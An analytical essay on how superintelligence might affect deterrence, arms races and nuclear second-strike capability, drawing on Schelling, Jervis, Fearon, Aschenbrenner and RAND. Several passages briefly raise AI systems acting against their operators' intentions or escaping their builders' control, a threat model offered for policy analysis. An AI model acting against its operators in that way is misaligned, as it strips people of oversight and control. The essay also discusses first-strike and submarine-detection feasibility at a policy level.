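# Superintelligence and national defence: deterrence, arms races and the alternatives to military build-up

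## What deterrence is and what superintelligence would have to change

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the would-be attacker that it would lose more than it gained. States also protect themselves by building forces that can stop an attack, arming to stay ahead of rivals, and signing agreements that limit what everyone may build. Much of the theory behind these choices dates from the first three decades of nuclear weapons. It usually deals with governments that are run by people, can roughly count one another's missiles, and have years to react to a new one. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might change some of these conditions and leave others alone.

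### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment means preventing an attack by threatening to inflict unacceptable harm afterwards. Deterrence by denial means preventing an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), by the political scientist Glenn Snyder, drew this distinction, which matters because the same weapon is rarely good at both. A minefield is useful for denial, while a missile submarine is useful for punishment but cannot stop an incoming warhead. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that the American ability to kill a hundred million people in the Soviet Union was useless for stopping a Soviet attack. It was valuable because it could lead Soviet leaders to expect retaliation before they decided whether to attack.

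Schelling noted that force used for denial works on anything, including weeds and floods. Punishment works only by influencing someone's decision, so it also requires that the state making the threat be able to carry it out and that the target believe it would. Schelling illustrated the need for belief in the book's next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, with Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a bomb-maker walks freely past the London police with explosives in his jacket and a hand on the detonator. The police leave him alone because they believe he would set them off. American alliances also depended on such belief. Nobody doubted that US troops would defend California, but Schelling had heard Frenchmen doubt that the United States would fire missiles at Russia on behalf of France.

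The remaining condition concerns the target, which must have something to lose and be able to hear the threat, understand it and control its own behaviour. It must also believe that giving way will spare it, since a target that expects to die whatever it does has no reason to comply. Schelling's everyday example is a driver who claims the right of way by risking a collision. This works if the other driver values his car but, as Schelling remarked in passing in 1966, not against "an unmanned vehicle".

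### Second-strike capability

Before nuclear weapons, an army usually had to win before it could devastate the enemy's population. In the First World War, Germany could not reach most French civilians without breaking through the Allied lines. In the Second, its V-2 rockets could hit Britain but carried too little explosive to be decisive. Schelling's central point about nuclear weapons is that a state can now devastate a population without first defeating its army, so even the losing side can do it to the winner. He insisted that this and the speed of the destruction were new, but the killing power was not. Japan was defenceless by August 1945, and the United States could probably have exterminated its people without a single atomic bomb.

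Deterrence depends on weapons surviving an attack long enough to be fired. Schelling illustrated the problem with two gunfighters in a Western town. Each can certainly kill the other, but only the slower one dies. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, removes the advantage of shooting first. States get it by hiding, moving or burying their weapons. The United States has bombers and keeps missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

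In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, described three ways an attacker could take this capability away. It could find and destroy every weapon at once in a disarming first strike, cut the networks through which leaders order retaliation, or build missile defences good enough to stop any weapons that survived a first strike.

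A secure second strike limits what a rival can achieve with any other advantage. Winter-Levy said that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which will run more risk, a "balance of nerves". The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior, yet there are firm limits to what the United States can make Russia do on matters that Russian leaders regard as vital. A country that led the world in AI would face the same limits unless its AI removed them. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), doubts that AI would do so.

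### The security dilemma

States that want only to keep what they have might still arm against one another, because the steps one state takes for its own safety can make others less safe. This is called the security dilemma, and its best-known treatment is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978). One of his examples is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built a powerful navy of its own, British leaders objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. Jervis thought they were half right, but had overlooked the threat their own navy posed to Germany.

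The dilemma eases under two conditions: when defence has the advantage, so that territory is easier to hold than to take, and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Jervis judged the first condition partly by whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If it can spend less, each response in an arms race can be smaller than the move that provoked it, and the race winds down. The second condition holds when, for example, a country has only forts, fixed guns and a small army to man them. Its neighbours can see that it cannot invade anyone, and they get a warning if it starts building forces for attack.

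| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arming for safety resembles preparing an attack, and striking first pays | A security dilemma, though states can often be safe at the same time |
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; potential victims get a warning | Doubly stable |

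Jervis thinks most of history fits the case where defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive weapons look alike. European leaders before 1914 believed they were in the doubly dangerous case, where the weapons look alike and offence has the advantage. They raced to mobilise first, even though the technology of the time favoured defence. Leaders could make a similar mistake about AI, which is hard to assess.

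No country can stop a large nuclear missile attack, but Jervis argued that second-strike capability has the same effect as a strong defence, because both sides can have it at once and neither gains by shooting first. When he wrote, deterring a direct attack on the United States cost less than one percent of the country's national product. By the same logic, anything that shields a country's own cities, such as missile defence or a means of hunting enemy submarines, is threatening, because a state that no longer fears retaliation is freer to attack. That reasoning was one of the grounds for the American and Soviet agreements limiting anti-missile systems.

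It is often difficult to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said in the disarmament talks between the wars that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". AI looks particularly hard to classify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that its military and civilian uses are often functionally identical. A government can also worry too much about the security dilemma. Jervis thought that British leaders in the 1930s, with the origins of the First World War in mind, mistook Hitler for a man with limited grievances whom a fairer settlement would satisfy.

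### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at about human level or better. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers on defence do not always distinguish the two. Most definitions in the collection by Kreps and colleagues describe AGI as working "at or beyond" human level, which covers both. The distinction matters because the effects of superintelligence are harder to predict. A state with AGI has, in effect, an enormous and inexpensive staff of competent engineers, analysts and hackers, and its rivals can make a fair guess at what such a staff could do. Superintelligence might produce methods that no strategist has thought of. Winter-Levy acknowledged that, in the search for submarines, he could assess extensions of known techniques but not inventions that nobody can yet describe.

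Forecasters disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replied that their main evidence, faster progress at the AI company Anthropic, is about automating AI research and doesn't show whether other fields will follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but also notes that many people are sceptical. The record of past forecasts supports taking early dates seriously, since Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of them and found that most predicted slower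 progress than occurred. Croxton (2026) covered the early dates for military readers in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, on the news site Defense One.

### Changed quantities and changed logic

New technology usually makes weapons faster, cheaper or more accurate, and states adjust how many they buy and where they put them. Occasionally, it means that the old reasons for buying weapons no longer apply.

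Drones have had a marked effect on the war in Ukraine, but they look like a change in quantities. Tsiporah Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, calls drone swarms a tactical revolution and likens the disruption to blitzkrieg, but doubts that they will stay decisive because countermeasures are developing so quickly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) goes further, arguing that the trends in Ukraine together amount to a revolution in military affairs, a structural shift in warfare. Hoffman, Ekici and Ruth (2026), in *Does the Evolution of Drone Warfare in Ukraine Constitute a Revolution*, ask whether drones have brought an even deeper change, a "military revolution". Even if Carnegie's claim is right, it is about how armies fight. Drones have not made either Russia or Ukraine safe from retaliation by the other, or given either a lead that the other could not counter.

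The 1973 Arab-Israeli war is also a precedent for caution in judging whether weapons favour offence or defence. Analysts concluded afterwards that $20,000 missiles had beaten half-million-dollar tanks and restored the advantage to the defence. Jervis reported that further study led to no firm judgment either way.

The hydrogen bomb undermined British defence plans, which had envisaged an atomic exchange followed by "broken-backed" warfare, in which the crippled countries fought on. In April 1954 a former minister told the House of Commons, as Hansard (1954) records, that a single blow could now destroy a great industrial city. That July, the newspaper report *NO H-BOMB DEFENCE* reported the prime minister, Winston Churchill, as saying that there was no defence against the hydrogen bomb, but that there were deterrents. By March 1955 Britain had started to make the weapon itself. In a speech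 recorded in Hansard (1955), Churchill described "an immense gulf" between the atomic and the hydrogen bomb, and hoped for a stage at which "safety will be the sturdy child of terror", a line quoted in UK Parliament's *The Hydrogen Bomb*. More fighters and shelters could not protect the country from such a weapon, so the main job of Britain's most important forces became to make an attack pointless.

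The hydrogen bomb was only a bigger bomb, but a change in quantity can be large enough to change the logic of deterrence. The point at which that happens may have little to do with how impressive the technology is. AI that located nine in ten of a rival's missile submarines would be a remarkable feat of engineering but might change very little, because one surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's figure. Deterrence would change much more if AI could reliably locate all the submarines, along with every missile silo and truck.

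People can also expect a change in the logic of deterrence that never comes. Jervis recalled the American argument over whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb. Supporters of a crash programme held that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Opponents thought the United States had a wide enough margin of safety to withstand a Soviet lead. The United States got the bomb first, but its lead did not become permanent because the Soviet Union followed within a few years.

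Analysts at RAND, a US research organisation, count five hard problems that AGI poses for national security. Three possible changes would reach the logic of deterrence itself:

- A threat might no longer deter, because AI had made retaliation avoidable.
- A lead might become one that rivals cannot close. Jervis's arms races settle down because the state that falls behind can restore its safety at a tolerable price. If AI does the research that produces better AI, the leader might pull away faster than anyone could follow.
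- The adversary might not be a state. A small group may have no territory to retaliate against. An AI system acting against its operators' intentions comes close to Schelling's unmanned vehicle, since nobody would know what it had to lose, if anything.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, nuclear retaliation could continue to deter governments but be useless against a runaway AI system.

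### Military strategies and the alternatives

The three military strategies are superiority, retaliation and sabotage. Superiority means keeping a lead large enough to win a war or to make rivals give way without one. Retaliation is deterrence by punishment. Sabotage means disabling a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Under a proposed doctrine called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

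The alternatives are resilience, agreed limits and sharing. Resilience is the ability to absorb an attack, accident or surprise and keep functioning. Agreed limits restrict what states may develop, with some means of checking, and sharing gives other countries a stake in the technology or access to it. None of these requires trusting other governments. Jervis argued that resilience lets a state wait to see what its rival does, because it can survive a broken promise or a surprise attack, while a fragile state has to arm at the first ambiguous sign. He also warned that a state that is safe because it is stronger than most others can still exploit them, so they arm anyway.

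Real policies mix the two lists. A hardened silo, for example, is a resilience measure that protects the ability to retaliate. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists three ways to avert attacks on AGI projects: protecting the facilities, threatening to hit back, and reassuring rivals through transparency or shared technology. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause and governments then to reach an international agreement, partly because of an ordinary security concern that China could probably steal the method for training the most advanced systems.

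The naval agreements of 1922 were a mixture as well. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Both countries kept their fleets, but the terms made it hard for either to attack the other at home. Jervis counted this as at least a temporary success. By 1941, when Japan set out to control Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, the two countries could no longer both protect what they held.

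## Whether a lead in AI can become lasting dominance

An actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this definition in 2014, and *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), quotes it. This is a high standard for any technology to meet. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, and it did not come close to world domination.

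Several lesser advantages are often mistaken for this one. A first-mover advantage is any benefit of developing a technology before rivals, whether brief or lasting, so an army that gets better drones six months early has one. A wonder weapon is a single invention that beats whatever the other side has, at least until they find a way to counter it. In a general shift in power, a technology changes what makes countries strong, and the gains may go to a state that adopted it well rather than to the inventor. Decisive economic advantage, Sytsma's term, is an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time to matter, though the leading state might never try to dominate anyone.

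The wonder weapon and the shift in power come from RAND's list of five hard national security problems, which Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published in February 2025. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, explained them to a US Senate subcommittee the following month:

1. Wonder weapons. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot answer with one of its own.
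2. Systemic shifts. AGI might change whether hiding is easier than finding, for instance, or whether a few precise weapons beat a mass of crude ones.
3. Empowered nonexperts. AGI might coach people through making dangerous weapons, though knowing how to build one is not the same as building it.
4. Artificial entities. An AI system might act in the world on its own account, against its operators' intentions.
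5. Instability. A race for AGI might start a war even if AGI disappoints, because governments act on what they believe about it.

Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that wonder weapons and systemic shifts in power are too unlikely to justify an all-out arms race or attacks on a rival's projects. He would put more effort into preventing nonexperts from using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and, to a lesser extent, into reducing instability.

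### The argument for dominance

The argument that a lead in AI will become lasting dominance has four premises:

1. One state gets well ahead in AI.
2. It quickly turns the lead into usable military or economic power.
3. Rivals cannot copy or counter it in time.
4. The leader stays in control of its own AI.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 24%. That is much lower than 70%, but still high enough to worry a defence ministry.

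Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the case in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He argues that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, it will soon improve itself to superintelligence, and its owner will have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, all smarter than the best humans. He expects them to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years in AI would equal 20 or 30 years of ordinary weapons development, which is about the lead he thinks the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

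The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead can be decisive without a miraculous invention. It is weaker evidence about how quickly such a lead can become a military advantage, because the coalition had already built its equipment and trained its troops to use it.

Aschenbrenner answers that robots will take over physical labour too. Factories would then multiply and the economy might grow by tens of percent a year. If the leader grew at 30% a year and an equally large rival at 3%, the leader's economy would be about ten times as large after a decade. He also thinks a lead of only months might be enough if AI went from human level to far beyond it in that time, and that the leader would be able to destroy even an enemy's nuclear forces. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls this family of views the "dominance doctrine", whose core claim is that whoever first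 automates AI research can turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one.

The automation of AI research has now started. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, reported that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about summer 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He wants to slow down, but thinks China limits how far democracies can do so. If American companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects could overtake them. Amodei says those projects would then be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones (passage quoted in full in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*).

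### Getting ahead and being copied

Research that speeds itself up widens the leader's advantage, while imitation narrows it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that does its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader. Suppose the fraction is 10% and the leader's own research adds one more unit of capability a month than the follower's. The gap will grow to ten units and stop there, because the follower then gains as much by copying as it loses by being slower. If the leader's monthly margin doubles, the gap settles at 20. The gap grows without limit only if the margin itself keeps growing, which automated AI research is supposed to achieve.

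A lead measured in months can be misleading, because six months is a larger gap in capability when AI improves faster. Aschenbrenner's claim that months could be decisive requires each month to bring more progress, but it doesn't require China to fall more months behind.

So far a large advantage in computing power has produced only a modest one in models. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, wrote in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American firms control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10%, yet their best models already differed only marginally for many practical uses. Anthropic, in a 2026 policy paper on what AI leadership might look like in 2028, also says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" on model intelligence. According to The Decoder, the paper attributes this partly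 to smuggled chips and Chinese use of American computing power through foreign data centres. Kahl and Anthropic agree on how close the models are, although the newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of treating its beliefs about China as articles of faith. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, believes it would take many years to make superintelligence safe and thinks the American lead is far shorter than that.

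The quickest way for a rival to catch up is to steal the leader's models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that dominance probably requires a substantial lead, and that no laboratory can currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing its models. A thief would still need the computers to run a stolen model and the skill to improve it. Aschenbrenner expected the United States to lose its lead to theft unless its laboratories became much more secure. He warned that a rival with a stolen automated researcher could start its own self-improvement and, if it were less cautious, finish first. He therefore wanted the laboratories locked down, but the risk of theft is also a reason to doubt that anyone will get far ahead, since that security has to be in place before the lead becomes valuable.

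The record of close competition comes mostly from the years before AI did much AI research, so it doesn't show whether self-improvement will widen a lead faster than copying narrows it. Still, given that record, the burden of proof is on those who expect a small gap to become a very large one.

### How an economic lead could feed itself

Sytsma's model shows that a lead can grow even when knowledge leaks steadily to the follower. It has a leader and a follower, which could be countries or blocs, and tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Using AI teaches its makers how to improve it, and better AI gets more use. When hardware is plentiful and any initial head start has worn off, the core of the model comes down to two equations:

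- yearly change in the quality gap = *b* × usage gap − *c* × quality gap
- yearly change in the usage gap = *r* × quality gap − *d* × usage gap

In Sytsma's development flywheel, the lead grows if *b* × *r* is greater than *c* × *d*. Here *b* is how much the leader learns from wider use, and *r* is how much use increases as AI improves. The follower closes the quality gap at rate *c* and the usage gap at rate *d*.

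A lead could meet the mathematical condition for divergence and still grow too slowly to matter to anyone planning a defence budget. Sytsma notes that a catch-up rate of 0.14 a year would halve a gap in about five years. If *c* and *d* are both 0.14 and *b* and *r* are both 0.15, the lead grows by only 1% a year and takes about 70 years to double. If *b* and *r are both 0.5 instead, it doubles in about two years.

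There are two other routes to lasting dominance. One is an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up AI research by more than copying can offset, so that *c* in effect becomes negative. The other is investment in hardware. If a shortage of chips and electricity limits how much AI anyone can use, both sides slow down, but the leader can spend its extra income on data centres, use more AI in them, learn more and earn more.

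This partly answers the objection about theft. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma observes that efficiency gains like those made by the Chinese company DeepSeek can close a gap in capability without closing the gaps in use or infrastructure. Similarly, stealing a model does not give a country more data centres. The same reasoning could favour China, though, if Chinese firms put slightly worse AI into many more factories and learned from using it.

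Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. The follower caught up in some, while in others a modest lead became an enormous one. The most severe category was a hundredfold gap in income. Followers who acted early did much better than those who waited and had a fair chance of breaking the hardware and flywheel loops, but an intelligence explosion was generally hard to stop once it had begun.

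The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, that its owners can control it, and that the rates stay constant. The last assumption matters a lot because, as Sytsma acknowledges, the gap would tend to level off, though perhaps at a very high level, if followers tried harder as they fell further behind. The report is therefore more useful for identifying what governments should measure, such as how fast each side is adopting AI, than for predicting which side will dominate.

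Wealth also doesn't guarantee military control, because nuclear weapons protect poor states as well as rich ones. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which is quite secure against invasion despite its tiny economy. A country with a decisive economic advantage could outspend its rivals and win over their allies but still be unable to occupy their capitals.

### From an idea to usable power

Fearon's main objection to rapid dominance is that AI produces ideas, and turning an idea for a weapon into an armed force takes much more work. Someone has to build factories and set up production, and the military then has to make thousands of small decisions about how to use the weapon. The people involved want different things, and each knows things the others don't. Fearon thinks some of these limits are as firm as the laws of physics. He cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method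 of combining people's preferences into a group choice can meet all of a short list of modest conditions.

The theorem may support Fearon's argument less than he wants. It rules out a perfect method of group choice, but armies get by with imperfect ones, and they can give orders. A state that replaced much of its workforce with machines would also have fewer people to persuade. Fearon's more practical point still holds. Reorganising an industry or an army takes time, and some governments are much better at it than others. He suspects that AI's greatest military benefit will go to whichever state uses it to make its defence industry far more efficient. Mitre similarly reads military history as showing that adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it.

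CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, reaches a similar conclusion about China and the United States. Building AGI would not automatically give either of them dominance. The AGI would have to do specific valuable tasks, and do them more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could raise or lower a superpower's influence:

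- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- control over the information that people around the world see
- new military capabilities
- a large-scale loss of control over the AI
- political effects at home and abroad

Being first could in some cases be a handicap. The state with the most advanced AI might be the first to lose control of it. It might also be the first to face social disruption, which is presumably why CNAS recommends programmes to cushion the effects of AGI on American society.

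### A worked example: a better drone swarm

A state with a one-year lead in AI might use it to design a drone swarm that can find targets and coordinate attacks without pilots. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study by a former Army aviation officer, identifies eight kinds of obstacle to such a force. These obstacles translate into roughly five steps.

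1. Make the design work on a real drone. Small drones cannot carry much computing power, and the best object-detection software that fits on such devices performs about 30% worse than laboratory versions. Swarms in Ukraine still need at least one pilot. AI could shorten this step a great deal, since writing control software and making models smaller are work for a computer.
2. Test it. The self-driving car company Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, and no army has anything similar for a battlefield. Simulations can replace some flights. They are less good at anticipating an enemy, as US Marines showed when they fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes. A rich state could run many trials at once, but each would still take as long as it takes.
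3. Get approval and money. AI can draft a contract or a safety review in minutes, but officials and legislators then have to agree to it. This step depends mostly on how urgent they think the matter is.
4. Build the swarm in large numbers. AI could plan the factory and look for substitute parts. It would still need existing factories to make the new one's machinery. For the United States, Steckler says, mass production would require alternatives to Chinese components that do not yet exist.
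5. Prepare the military to use it. Units need new training, supply chains and tactics, and commanders need to trust the machines. The US Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. Simulators would help with training, and a swarm without pilots needs fewer trained people, but a reorganisation on this scale is slow.

Speeding up one step saves at most the time that step used to take. If a six-year programme includes two years of design, cutting the design work to a month still leaves just over four years of other work. That gives a rival that was one year behind ample time to develop or steal a similar design. If the United States leads and China is the rival, China also starts with the factories that make the parts.

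Steckler thinks a major war would remove most of the delays, but not the shortage of components or the difficulty of fitting new systems together, and the war might end before the force was ready.

AI spreads much faster when it improves equipment that an army already has. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells AI guidance modules for $300 a drone. According to figures that Steckler cites from another think tank, AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. In American targeting software, an older kind of AI that recognises objects in images raised the number of targets the military could process in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's model Claude raised it to 5,000. The United States then struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran, but Steckler sees no strategic success from those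 strikes.

A one-year lead could therefore be valuable in cyber operations, intelligence and anything else that needs only new software, but it is probably too short to build a new kind of army. Aschenbrenner's robot factories would speed up that work, but building the first ones would involve the same delays as the swarm.

### What rivals could do about it

A rival can counter a weapon without having an equivalent one. In Ukraine, jammers were the main defence against drones, and some units have responded by controlling their drones through fibre-optic cables. Fearon expects AI to favour the defender on land, because it will make weapons more accurate and attackers have to leave cover to take territory. He also expects better hacking to make both sides less confident that their equipment will work in combat, which could make them slower to start a war.

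He makes an exception for a state that could find and remove every intruder in its own networks while disabling its enemy's communications. Such a state might win a conventional war before the enemy recovered. This is the most plausible way for a short lead to produce a large military result, because it needs hardly any factories. But the advantage might last only until the enemy had rebuilt its networks.

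A short lead in military technology can help a state win territory. Azerbaijan adopted drones early, for example, which helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Fearon thinks a temporary advantage in targeting could matter a great deal in an attack on Taiwan, particularly if China had it first and used it to disable American forces in the region. But a better-equipped state can take an important territory from a rival without coming to dominate the world.

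### One race or several

Kahl sees several contests between the United States and China rather than a single race with a finish line. The two countries are competing to build the best models, secure computing power, get other countries to use their technology, and put AI into robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one contest doesn't bring a lead in the others. He thinks the most likely outcome is a lopsided balance in which American companies sell the most advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread cheaper AI around the world and build it into machines. RAND similarly lists five races, including one to manage the risks of AI itself. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares the contest to a marathon in which countries try to spread AI through their economies.

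Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, raised the same objection to Amodei by asking what the lead would consist of. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he argues that a higher score for a Chinese model would not produce any drones, and that Amodei did not explain how one leads to the other. Bauschard wants to know whether a supposed advantage works outside a benchmark, whether it is big enough to defeat countermeasures, and whether it will outlast the next model release. His example of an advantage that would meet these tests is a Chinese ability to hack American weapons and infrastructure that American systems could neither detect nor repair.

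People who think a lead could become lasting dominance can accept all this as a description of 2026, because their claim is about superintelligence. It would be good at designing robots, running factories and planning logistics, and so help its owner in every race at once. Bauschard replies that if AI became powerful enough to make factories, minerals and alliances unimportant, it might not obey the country that built it. He accuses Amodei of forgetting this when writing about China. The accusation is not quite fair, because the passage Bauschard quotes says that Chinese projects could dominate democracies "even if they avoid those risks". Amodei therefore states the assumption of control openly, though he does not defend it.

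There may also be no clear moment when anyone wins. CNAS divides the future into four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. It warns that these phases could blur together if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved. CNAS also advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, which makes sense only if the country that comes second can still catch up.

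## Whether nuclear retaliation would still deter

A state with a commanding lead in AI might outproduce its rivals and defeat their armies, but any rival with a second-strike capability could still destroy its cities. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that whether nuclear deterrence survives AGI matters more than who gets AGI first. In their view, the winner of the race will not rule the world if deterrence holds, but the world will become much more dangerous if it fails, whoever wins.

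An attacker would probably combine the three ways to defeat a second strike: destroying the defender's weapons, disabling its command network and intercepting whatever it still launches. Missile defence is much easier when a first strike has left only a few missiles to stop.

### Auctions instead of wrestling matches

In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues at length that deterrence would survive. He compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger, stronger or more skilful side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which the bids are risks, an idea close to Winter-Levy's "balance of nerves". Each side can take steps that make nuclear war a little more likely, and a side losing on the battlefield can still raise the bid because it still has its missiles. The winner is often the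 side that cares more about whatever is in dispute, even if it is much weaker.

North Korea, Fearon's example of a poor state that nuclear weapons protect, has less than half of South Korea's population and about 2% of China's. Before nuclear weapons, he says, such a country would have been helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. American superiority in warheads, tanks and money has not even persuaded Kim Jong Un to give up the weapons. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy put the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea over the North at a thousandfold. If AI made it ten thousandfold, it is hard to see what difference that would make. However, North Korea could also do terrible damage to Seoul with conventional missiles, so the example is not a pure test of nuclear deterrence.

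Nuclear weapons deter only when the stakes are high enough to make the threat believable. Goldstein and Salib point out that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. They think a United States that lost the AI race could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the rest of the world. For example, it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over the South China Sea.

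### Finding and destroying the weapons

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Superintelligence is supposed to help find them by combining evidence too faint for human analysts, including sounds, small magnetic disturbances from steel hulls, and surface wakes that satellite radar can pick up. Underwater drones could then follow each submarine. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (AI Frontiers), Pimpale (2026) also describes satellites that scan the water with lasers and, in clear weather, might detect even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres.

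The defender can jam sensors, play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines close to home, where its own sensors and ships protect them. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick that concludes missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years. Fearon relays a suggestion from a colleague, Andrew Lim, to put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. Enemy ships could not follow them there, but satellites would have much less water to search.

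AI is better suited to finding missile trucks. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training the software. An attacker would destroy a truck by bombarding the whole area where it might be, so a better estimate of its position saves warheads. The defender can respond without advanced AI by hanging nets over roads, building dummy trucks and driving the real ones faster. Moving at night or under cloud is less useful against radar satellites, which work in both conditions.

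Silo locations are well known, so an attacker has to hit the silos before the missiles leave. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale judges a surprise attack in peacetime to be the most feasible kind, because the missile trucks are then in their garrisons, the bombers are at their airfields and only a handful of submarines are at sea. Missiles fired from an attacker's submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. The defender could keep more submarines at sea and more trucks on the road, but this is expensive and makes accidents more likely.

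### How reliable a first strike has to be

Suppose the defender has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has about a 60% chance of destroying all ten (0.95 to the tenth power). With a 99% chance against each submarine, the overall chance rises to about 90%. To be 99% sure of destroying all ten, the attacker needs about a 99.9% chance against each.

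| Chance of destroying each submarine | All of three, independently | All of ten, independently | All of ten, if one shared method decides every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 95% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 99.9% |

Assuming that each submarine's fate is independent of the others' favours the defender. The assumption fits an attacker that hunts each submarine separately, but not one that makes a breakthrough in detection. Suppose that a new kind of sensor has a 95% chance of working, and that it exposes every submarine if it works. Each submarine is in as much danger as before, but the chance of destroying all ten rises from 60% to 95%. If the sensor fails, all ten survive instead of one or two, but this hardly helps deterrence, because even one survivor would be a disaster for the attacker.

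A defender can protect its ability to retaliate by keeping several kinds of nuclear weapon, since a sensor that exposes submarines probably won't expose missile trucks. Britain relies on submarines alone, so it is the most vulnerable to a single breakthrough in detection.

Strategists have argued for decades about whether a nearly successful strike is worth anything. According to Winter-Levy, most academic theorists think destroying 90% of Russian or Chinese weapons would be almost pointless, because the other 10% would still devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Fearon's auction partly supports this view, because a state that expects to lose two cities can bid higher than one that expects to lose 20. AI could therefore shift bargaining power well before it made a disarming first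 strike safe.

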